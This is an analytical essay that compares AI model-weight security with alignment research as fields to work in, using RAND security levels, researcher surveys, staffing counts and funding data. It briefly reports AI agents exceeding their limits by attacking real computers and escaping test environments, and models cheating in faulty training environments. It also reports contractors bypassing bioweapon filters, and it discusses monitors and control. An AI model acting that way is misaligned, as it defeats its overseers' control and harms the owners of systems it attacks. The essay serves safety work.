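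The cases are even weaker evidence about whether a model would knowingly cause a catastrophe. Moody objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human and hides other important issues. METR (2026) described incidents more carefully in its June progress report, charting them by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. A model that attacks real computers because it believes they are part of a test has exceeded its limits, but this doesn't show that it would knowingly harm people. A catastrophe would probably also require the model to hide its plans for a long time and overcome people's attempts to stop it.

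Three years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence about how likely one is, whether from theft or misalignment. If the chance were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of getting through three years without one. At 1% a year, that chance would be 97%. And the models of those years were weaker than the ones developers are training now.

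## How much progress another person can make

RAND's five security levels give a rough measure of progress in protecting model weights. Alignment research has no comparable scale, so the evidence there comes from surveys and experiments.

### The five security levels

RAND published the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing more than 30 security and AI experts. Each level is defined by which attackers would probably fail to steal a model's weights, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

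| Level | Attackers who would probably fail | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
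| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations, which they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | A fully isolated network for weights that are not serving customers, eight independent layers |

Extra layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer stops half of the attackers who reach it, two layers let 25% through, four let 6% through and eight let 0.4% through. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several at once, so they add less protection than in this example.

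### One open route can be enough

Each layer of security protects only against attacks that have to pass through it. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and good protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. If a developer guards its main servers perfectly but forgets a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, a thief can take that copy.

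In this invented example, a developer has five separate weak points, and an attacker who tries any one of them has a 60% chance of success. The table shows the chance of theft as engineers fix the weak points one at a time.

| Routes still open | Attacker tries every open route | Attacker tries one of the five at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 48% |
| 3 | 94% | 36% |
| 2 | 84% | 24% |
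| 1 | 60% | 12% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each repair lowers the chance of theft by 12 percentage points if the attacker tries only once. If the attacker tries every route, the first repair lowers it by less than 2 points and the last by 60. Opportunistic criminals are closer to the first kind of attacker, so ordinary security work steadily reduces the risk from them. A state that badly wants a particular model is closer to the second, so an engineer defending against it may see little benefit until her colleagues have closed nearly every other route.

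How much she adds then depends on what the developer would do without her. If it would close all five routes anyway, she only helps it finish sooner. If it would stop after three and she closes a fourth, the chance of theft falls from 84% to 60%. That is a large gain for one person, though the developer is still not safe.

The persistent attacker in the table is also too powerful, because real attempts cost money and can alert the target when they fail. According to Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose their targets with some care. They often rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. Each use risks exposing the flaw, and finding a new one can cost millions of dollars. Ladish thought SL4 might protect a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. A leading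 AI developer is probably much higher on the list, but better security could still delay a theft until the weights were worth less to the thief.

RAND warns against measuring security by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has it can use it in many operations. So an engineer who seems to have added $500,000 to the cost of a theft may have added much less.

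### Where developers stand

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. RAND's interim report had suggested that the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years, and Ladish said he didn't know enough to judge that figure. These estimates, like Ladish's guess that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget, are almost three years old. Models were much weaker then, and security teams were smaller.

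Later that year, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. It had left out measures that would need novel research, which supports Ladish's view that the problem is mostly engineering. But engineers still had to develop many of the remaining measures, and some could take years to put in place.

Progress in 2025 was modest. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for a similar case. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were claiming their security could keep extremists from stealing weights. That claim does not address states,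 but it is roughly a claim of SL3 security if it covers well-funded terrorist groups, which RAND puts at that level.

The clearest judgement for 2026 is in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos. It puts frontier developers at about SL3 but doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion. It also notes that Anthropic has adopted one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run, and part of another, which limits outgoing data. Anthropic enforces that limit through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce it.

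Outsiders can't properly check these judgements because developers don't publish their security levels, as the speaker in FAR.AI's undated talk *Security* points out. The speaker also says that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

If Ladish and the 2026 essay are both right, developers have moved up by less than one level in more than two years, although at least one greatly enlarged its security team. The new staff may still have achieved a lot, because a developer's level depends on its weakest routes, and engineers can close many of them before the level changes.

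An incident at Anthropic shows how a developer can overlook a security gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any model weights, so protecting them better would not have prevented this misuse, but one careful person checking what suppliers could access might have.

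### What one security engineer cannot do alone

Moving from SL3 towards SL5 takes much more than additional engineers. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks nobody is likely to build one without help from the US government. He suggests starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. An engineer who solves a design problem in a prototype could save a lot of time and money later, but only if someone builds the full version.

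Chaver describes a similar chain for security research in general. A research organisation defines a problem and proposes solutions, a technical organisation develops them, and standards then encourage or force companies to adopt them. A good proposal protects nothing until the other two steps happen, so another person may do the most good at whichever step is holding up the rest, such as engineering or drafting a standard.

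The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A few more good engineers could nearly complete the work if the first group is right, but if the second is right, much of the work towards SL5 would add little protection against the attackers RAND designed SL5 to stop.

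The experts similarly disagreed about particular measures. Some said that weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them, while others thought such a severe cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which Brundage recommends. Supporters thought the limits would be very effective and hardly affect normal work, while critics thought they would do little good and greatly hinder legitimate use.

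A company can make the task smaller by starting with the most dangerous models that it uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends this, partly because it would let companies try out stricter security before applying it everywhere. These models include versions without safety training and the deliberately faulty ones that alignment researchers study. There may be many of them, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). But most of these models probably have far fewer users than a public product, so one engineer could tighten access to them without rebuilding the whole company's systems.

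### What researchers think $10 million could achieve

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for IAPS, rated security and alignment on the same scale. It divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 research areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the subjects they knew about and made 546 assessments in total, or about five per area.

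Respondents gave two scores, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

- Importance was agreement that solving an area's main challenges, and applying the solutions, would significantly lower the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability was agreement that about $10 million in extra, targeted funding over two years would produce significant and measurable progress on those challenges.

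The table gives the average scores for the areas closest to the choice between security and alignment, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
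| Data centre security | 4.14 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| **Containment** | | |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| **Alignment** | | |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
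| Studying misalignment in model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) |

Some of the alignment work in the table looks more tractable than security, but not all of it. Respondents thought the security areas were important but doubted that $10 million would advance them much. They were more hopeful about testing models for deception, but less hopeful about the deeper alignment problems. One of these, eliciting latent knowledge, scored the same for tractability as weight security.

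O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but clearly lower for tractability. Six are in security, including access control, weight security and the software supply chain. The other three are understanding how models reason, eliciting latent knowledge, and a method that uses weaker AI systems to train stronger ones. According to the survey's summary, such work probably needs larger, multi-year programmes. In both fields, therefore, a small team seems able to make progress soon on only some problems.

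The figures are too weak to rank individual areas. Only four people rated weight security. If one of them had scored its tractability a point higher, the average would have risen from 3.25 to 3.5, the same as for debate. Different people rated each area, and researchers may be too optimistic about their own subject. Data centre security was among the areas where respondents disagreed most, so its average of 3.43 doesn't mean that most of them considered it moderately tractable.

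The respondents may have been better placed to judge alignment than security. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written research papers, and 84% of those who described their background worked in machine learning, computer science or engineering. Probably few were engineers who defend a company's systems every day. The survey also ended in March 2025, before most of the recent progress in AI.

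The survey is also an imperfect guide because its question was about money rather than an additional person. If one researcher costs $300,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 17 people for two years, and AI agents might now do part of their work. Some areas may have scored badly because they need expensive hardware or a developer's cooperation. An engineer who joins a frontier developer may get both. She could then make more progress on weight security than the survey suggests, though she would still depend on the company's willingness to act.

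### Important security work is often the hardest

A newer study, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares different kinds of security work, with input from experts at RAND, the AI security company Irregular and other organisations. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others estimated how much effort each would take. Researchers then counted the public efforts already under way.

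They combined these figures into a score for cost-effectiveness:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National policy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with developers | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
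| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Studying how an AI might attack the computers that run it | 29.1 | 0.65 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out. The two at the top of this table depend mainly on governments. An excellent engineer could advise officials on them but could not write a country's deterrence policy alone. Confidential computing is much closer to an engineer's own work, and RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that it was a strategic next step. But of the 20 projects Gekker and colleagues list scores for, it has the lowest cost-effectiveness.

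Confidential computing could get that low score without being the hardest project, because the formula also lowers a project's score when other people are working on it. Suppose two projects are equally important and need the same effort, but nobody works on the first and nine teams work on the second. The second gets a tenth of the first one's score.

Dividing by the number of efforts also assigns each team an equal share of the project's value, which is closer to average value than to marginal value. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. A fourth team with the same chance would raise that to about 94%, a gain of about 6 percentage points, but the formula would assign it a quarter of the whole value. In a field where teams need each other's results, the formula could instead understate what a newcomer adds.

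The importance scores are also sensitive to a single expert's rating. Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of 14 experts changed a project's rating from 4 to 5, its average score would rise by more than 6 points. The gap between the first and fifth most important projects is smaller than that, so their exact order means little.

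Methods for auditing AI companies look like a promising area to work on because they score well on both measures. However, Irregular sells audits and security tests, and could profit if companies followed this advice. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. Even without the scores, there is a case for working on audits, since outsiders currently have no good way to confirm which security level a developer has reached.

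Studying how an AI might attack its own host is another promising area for a newcomer. Gekker and colleagues want machine learning researchers and security specialists to collaborate on this. Without the researchers, a team may misjudge what models will be able to do, and without the security specialists, it may produce warnings too abstract to act on. A newcomer could therefore add much more to a team that lacks their expertise than to one that already has it.

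### Progress in alignment is real but uneven

Recent experiments show that alignment researchers can find methods with large measurable effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

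In the same experiments, models trained directly on cases similar to those in the test did better on the test but not on separate audits. A developer that had looked only at the test would have thought this training worked. An additional researcher could therefore do a lot of good by designing better checks, even without inventing a new way to train models.

One successful experiment also doesn't show that alignment training usually carries over to new situations. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' work is valuable because they found some exceptions, but nobody yet knows how far those exceptions extend to much more capable models.

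In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment despite the methods published in May. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. This is weak evidence against the research, because the experiments used older models and the incidents gave Anthropic new information about existing models. But it shows that researchers can make clear progress on a method while the overall danger grows.

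Progress in interpretability has also been uneven. Lindsey's team has found it difficult to explain completely how a neural network works, and is now concentrating on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic is starting to base the monitors for its working systems on tools of this kind, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

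A new interpretability researcher who wants results soon would probably make more progress by improving these monitors than by seeking a complete explanation of a model. The team's shift could make the harder problem more neglected, and someone with a new idea might add more there than before. But one of the best-equipped teams in the field has just decided that its time is better spent elsewhere, so a newcomer without such an idea has little reason to expect more success.

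Monitoring may offer the fastest progress to people from either field. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the nine respondents who rated the oversight of AI agents agreed unusually closely that it was important and tractable. Alignment researchers can find signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, and security engineers can make sure that the model can't disable the monitoring. Stronger guarantees will take much longer to achieve. Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers scored only 2.75 for tractability in the same survey, and Gekker and colleagues gave one of their lowest cost-effectiveness scores to proving that an AI cannot take particular dangerous actions.

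## How many people work on each problem

In January 2026, about 120 people, many of them part time, were contributing to the AI security work most relevant to catastrophes. Together they did the work of 40 to 60 full-time people. A few months earlier, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people were working on technical AI safety, much of which is alignment research. By these counts, the technical safety workforce is about twelve times as large, but the ratio depends on who is counted in each field. Other choices can shrink the gap to about three to one or even remove it.

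The security figures come from Chaver's *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, which listed organisations and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The technical safety figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated the number of staff at 67 active organisations from their team pages, LinkedIn and published research. Both sources give totals in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time people count as one.

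| What the count covers | Date | Size | Method and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security shortlist (five problems) | January 2026 | About 120 contributors, or 40–60 FTE | Estimates by organisation; probably misses independent and unpublished work |
| Other security work related to AI | January 2026 | About 700–840 contributors | Same method; no FTE figure |
| Technical AI safety | September 2025 | 604 FTE | Estimates by organisation; misses people elsewhere |
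| Non-technical AI safety | September 2025 | 489 FTE | Same method; includes some people who work on other subjects |
| Anthropic's security team | February 2024 | A few dozen people | A former team member's outside impression |
| AI safety papers at two large conferences | 2026 | 999 papers | An AI model sorted papers by title and abstract; papers are not people |

The fair comparison is between the two FTE figures. Comparing 604 FTE with 120 contributors would understate the gap, at five to one, because it counts part-time security workers as full-time.

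### Inside the security count

Chaver gave a range for each area of work, splitting the first problem on the shortlist into theft and tampering.

| Area | Contributors |
|---|---|
| **On the shortlist** | |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Verifying what chips are doing | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from untrusted AI systems | 5–15 |
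| Controlling who may use a model, and for what | 2–10 |
| Preventing and detecting rogue deployments | 1–5 |
| **Left off the shortlist** | |
| Red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) | About 200 |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Proving where digital evidence comes from and who people are | 150–200 |
| Securing code that AI writes | 120–150 |
| Testing the hacking abilities of AI | 70–80 |
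| Recognising and reporting incidents | 5–10 |

More than half of the shortlist's contributors work on theft or tampering. Only 6 to 20 work on the two containment problems, untrusted AI labour and rogue deployments. Someone choosing by neglectedness alone would therefore pick containment over protecting model weights. Chaver calls the investigation shallow, and the smallest figures are the least reliable because one overlooked team of five could double the estimate for rogue deployments.

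Chaver left most of the other areas off the shortlist because they already have plenty of money, talent and attention. But incident reporting is also missing from the shortlist and has only 5 to 10 contributors, so the number of people in an area was not the only consideration.

Including all these areas would greatly change the comparison. AI security would have about 370 FTE instead of 50, if contributors in these areas spend about the same share of their time on AI security as those on the shortlist.

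### Inside the alignment count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigns each organisation to a single area. Adding up its list gives this breakdown.

| Area | FTE |
|---|---|
| Technical research on mixed or other subjects | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
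| AI control | 11 |
| Alignment of several interacting AI systems | 11 |
| Everything else | 38 |

The counts by area are rough. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers appear under interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under mixed research, regardless of what each person works on. The non-technical list has 223 FTE in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy and 26 in other work. Few of these people would choose between a security team and an alignment team, so they don't belong in the comparison.

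Some of the 604 FTE don't do alignment research either. Excluding security, control, forecasting and one group that studies how bad outcomes could become permanent leaves 565. Another 78 belong to MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which run programmes or host other people's research. Excluding them leaves 487, though some of these organisations also do their own research. Evaluators account for another 100, and many of their tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its goals. The strictest count, which excludes evaluators too, leaves about 390 FTE in alignment.

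That is almost the same as the 370 for security, but only because this comparison uses a broad definition of security and a narrow one of alignment. Comparing the security shortlist with all of technical safety would be the opposite mistake.

The alignment count also misses some people. It includes only 85 FTE at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, because it covers only teams that work full time on safety. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The count lists 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated that it had about 18.

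Another reader noticed that the newer count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the present total might be 50% to 100% higher than reported, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTE. But part of the revision came from a change in method, so it is weak evidence of an undercount that large.

### Researchers outside the safety organisations

In 2019, three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3%. Five of the 9 papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available did. Even allowing for some links that the search missed, most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the dedicated field.

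Suppose each of the other 804 papers took one person-year of work. About 60% of the safety papers since 2019 dealt with alignment subjects such as interpretability, alignment training and ways to supervise AI systems. If the same share holds for the 804, outsiders put about 480 person-years into alignment papers, more than the strictest count of the whole alignment field. The figure of one person-year per paper is invented, and many of these papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk. But an applicant who plans to work on a popular interpretability subject will compete with university researchers who aren't included in any count of the field.

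Another third of the papers dealt with robustness to attack, red-teaming and safeguards. This research protects models from their users, so some people would call it security, but it isn't on Chaver's shortlist and mostly needs machine learning skills. Only 9 papers since 2019 were about control and 5 about model organisms. Conference figures understate the amount of work on both subjects, because researchers often publish it as reports or blog posts.

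### Security staff at frontier developers

Chaver's figures appear to leave out most of the security staff at frontier developers. Chaver was counting people who had significantly advanced the field, and most engineers who keep one company safe would not qualify. According to Ladish's figures in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team had a few dozen people in February 2024 and planned to double. The doubled team alone could have been about as large as Chaver's whole estimate for theft and tampering.

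Anthropic's security team had grown along with the company. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic's staff rose from 85 to 300 in 2023, while OpenAI's rose from 375 in February to 770. If "a few dozen" meant 36 people, security made up about 12% of Anthropic's staff.

More recent totals are scarce, partly because companies move people between teams. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers also joined. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer.

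If the 150 engineers stayed for three months on average, they did about 38 person-years of work, which is close to the lower estimate of what everyone on Chaver's shortlist does in a year. Some of the engineers' work went into reliability and privacy, and few of them were security specialists. Still, they helped reduce the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and helped block outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. A new security engineer can't make those same improvements again.

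Alignment also gets temporary help of this kind. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, and the company found problems in more than 10%. It has found that faulty environments, especially ones that let a model cheat, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, so the engineers who repaired them were doing useful alignment work even if they weren't employed as alignment researchers.

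### Who should count

The count should include anyone whose work leaves less for the next person to do, even if they took the job for the salary. That includes developers' own security staff when they protect weights, training or internal AI agents. In its October roadmap, Anthropic plans to strengthen its defences against theft and tampering by July 2027. By January it also aims to have central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by employees or AI systems. These plans cover several of Chaver's problems.

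Most of the general security workforce fails the test, because work such as protecting a bank's payment system doesn't reduce what remains to be done at a frontier developer. Counting them would make AI security look thousands of times more crowded, since the unfilled security jobs that Schneier described in the United States alone outnumber Chaver's contributors by more than a thousand to one.

The same rule has to apply to alignment. A product engineer who removes opportunities for a model to cheat during training reduces what remains of the alignment problem, while one who gets a chatbot to follow formatting instructions does nothing about concealed goals.

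Suppose three frontier developers have 100 security staff each, and half of their work concerns weights, training or internal agents. That adds 150 FTE to the shortlist's 50, making 200. Suppose also that the alignment count missed as many people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as it found, which adds 85 and brings the total to about 690. The ratio of alignment to security workers then falls from 12:1 to about 3.5:1. The staffing figures are guesses, but there is little doubt that the gap narrows, because the original security count is so small that a few company teams can multiply it.

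Most of the added staff would work on theft and tampering. Companies have less reason to pay for techniques that let governments check one another's chips, so Chaver's 20 to 30 people may be close to the full number working on verification. Chaver's estimate of one to five people on rogue deployments is probably now too low, because it predates recent containment work at Anthropic. After its models entered real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, and moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments.

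### What people expected in 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that, within ten years, employers would want more than 25 security experts for roles focused on global catastrophic risks. They thought demand for more than 75 was at least plausible if advanced AI projects grew and attacks on them sharply intensified.

Both forecasts now look cautious. Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff in less than five years. Chaver found about 120 contributors, which is more than 75, but they amounted to only 40 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTE). Adding security staff at the developers would take the total well past 75 on either measure. But the forecast covered only jobs focused on catastrophic risk, and some of a developer's security staff do ordinary corporate work. Headcount also understates demand when posts are vacant.

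Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected the shortage of security people focused on these risks to continue, and the 2026 review from 80,000 Hours still describes one. Demand grew along with the number of people, but the kinds of openings changed. Someone who read the 2019 advice and spent five years training would have been too late to join a security team of two, but would have found far more jobs on established teams.

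### How much money each field has

Philanthropic funding is growing much faster than the number of people working in either field. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of funders, gives figures that add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Over the same period, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is expected to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

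The real increase may be smaller. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 includes only the grants it made public, and the estimate for Longview assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Some money also appears twice because one funder gives it to another.

Nobody can divide these totals reliably between security and alignment. Coefficient Giving treats "AI safety and security" as one area of grantmaking. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers cybersecurity, model safety, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Chaver expected that programme and the US government to fund defences against AI-enabled hacking. The totals also leave out what companies spend on their own security and alignment teams.

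The number of people in the two fields has not tripled in a year, so both probably have more money for each suitable worker than before. This makes another capable person more valuable compared with another donor, provided someone has time to supervise newcomers. Because this applies to both fields, it offers little help in choosing between them.

### When a small field should stay small

No single size is right for every field. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author contrasted Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone, with the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme. Some security problems may need only a few people. For example, a technical standard has to be written only once, and a second team drafting a rival version could make it harder for companies to agree on one.

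*Securing AI from exfiltration* names only a few groups working to prevent the theft of AI models. It lists RAND, the SL5 Task Force, developers' own teams and the Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters. Even in a small field, another group may achieve little if companies won't install what such groups design.

A field can also be small because few people can do the work, or because no organisation exists to employ those who can. Chaver found both problems on the shortlist, which is a good reason for a qualified person to join, though someone without the necessary skills would not relieve the shortage.

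Chaver also accepts that other subfields may be smaller than security and at least as important. Several of these are within alignment. The 2025 analysis found 11 FTE on AI control and 4 on monitoring models' written reasoning, far fewer than on the shortlist.

### How fast the gap could close

The technical safety field was growing by about 21% a year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. At that rate it would double in about 3.6 years, and the 604 FTE would have grown to about 760 by now. The true rate was probably higher, because the calculation treats each organisation as having had its present staff since the year it began. For example, the figures for 2010 include Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers. An earlier count of about 300 FTE in 2022 implies growth of 26% a year, though it covered fewer organisations.

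A reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, dedicated safety staff are becoming a smaller part of AI research even as their number rises. However, safety's share of conference papers is growing. Both can be true if most new safety researchers work outside the organisations counted.

As people join a field, the case for joining it weakens faster if the field is small. Twenty newcomers would increase a field of 50 FTE by 40%, but a field of 600 by 3%. If each doubling of a field achieves about the same amount, the next person's contribution halves whenever the field doubles. People are now trying to enlarge the AI security field. The page on exfiltration advertises Navigators, a programme to train people to lead such work, and Coefficient Giving offers money to people who want to move into the field.

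If the security shortlist grew by 50% a year from 50 FTE and technical safety grew by 21% a year from 604, they would have about 170 and 1,070 FTE after three years. Technical safety would then be about six times as large as the security shortlist, down from twelve times today. An engineer who can start next month can rely on today's gap, but a student who needs three years of training should use a forecast of the gap when they finish, and give it less weight because it may be wrong.

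## How AI that does the work changes the value of a person

Headcounts leave out the AI agents that now do part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's working time.

AI agents can lower or raise the value of an additional person, depending on which work that person can do. Suppose a research project takes 30 hours of writing code and running experiments, and 10 hours of choosing the question and judging the results. If agents take over the 30 hours, someone who can only write code and run experiments adds almost nothing, but someone who can choose questions and judge results can finish four projects in the 40 hours that one used to take.

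The second person can't handle more than four projects, however good the agents become at coding, because each project still needs ten hours of her time. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and limit further progress. A shortage of computing power could also limit progress.

Both effects have begun. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell this year as AI took over this task, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems.

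METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much AI multiplies a person's output. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. The pilot compares two models on one easily measured task, so it doesn't show how much either would help with research in general.

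### More flaws found than fixed

AI is very good at finding security flaws, partly because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic (2026), reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

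Some software makers are fixing far more security flaws than before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). According to 80,000 Hours, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

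Elsewhere, repairs are far behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the others may have been reported recently, or fixed without the ledger being updated. But a small software project can't put as many engineers on repairs as Microsoft can.

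Suppose AI finds 400 flaws in a month and a team has time to repair 100. Another person who finds flaws only makes the queue longer. If attackers will exploit 1.4% of the flaws, about six of the 400 are dangerous, and a team that picks 100 at random will probably repair one or two of them. Someone who can tell which flaws an attacker would use could get most of the six repaired, even if the team still repairs only 100. So skill at choosing what to repair may be scarcer than skill at repairing.

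These figures mostly concern ordinary software. A frontier developer can set many agents to work on its own code, so it is more likely to be short of people for hardware and physical protection. An agent can help design a chip or a package that reports tampering, but people still have to manufacture it, test it and guard the building. 80,000 Hours already counts hardware and verification among the worst shortages, though it doesn't say that AI caused them.

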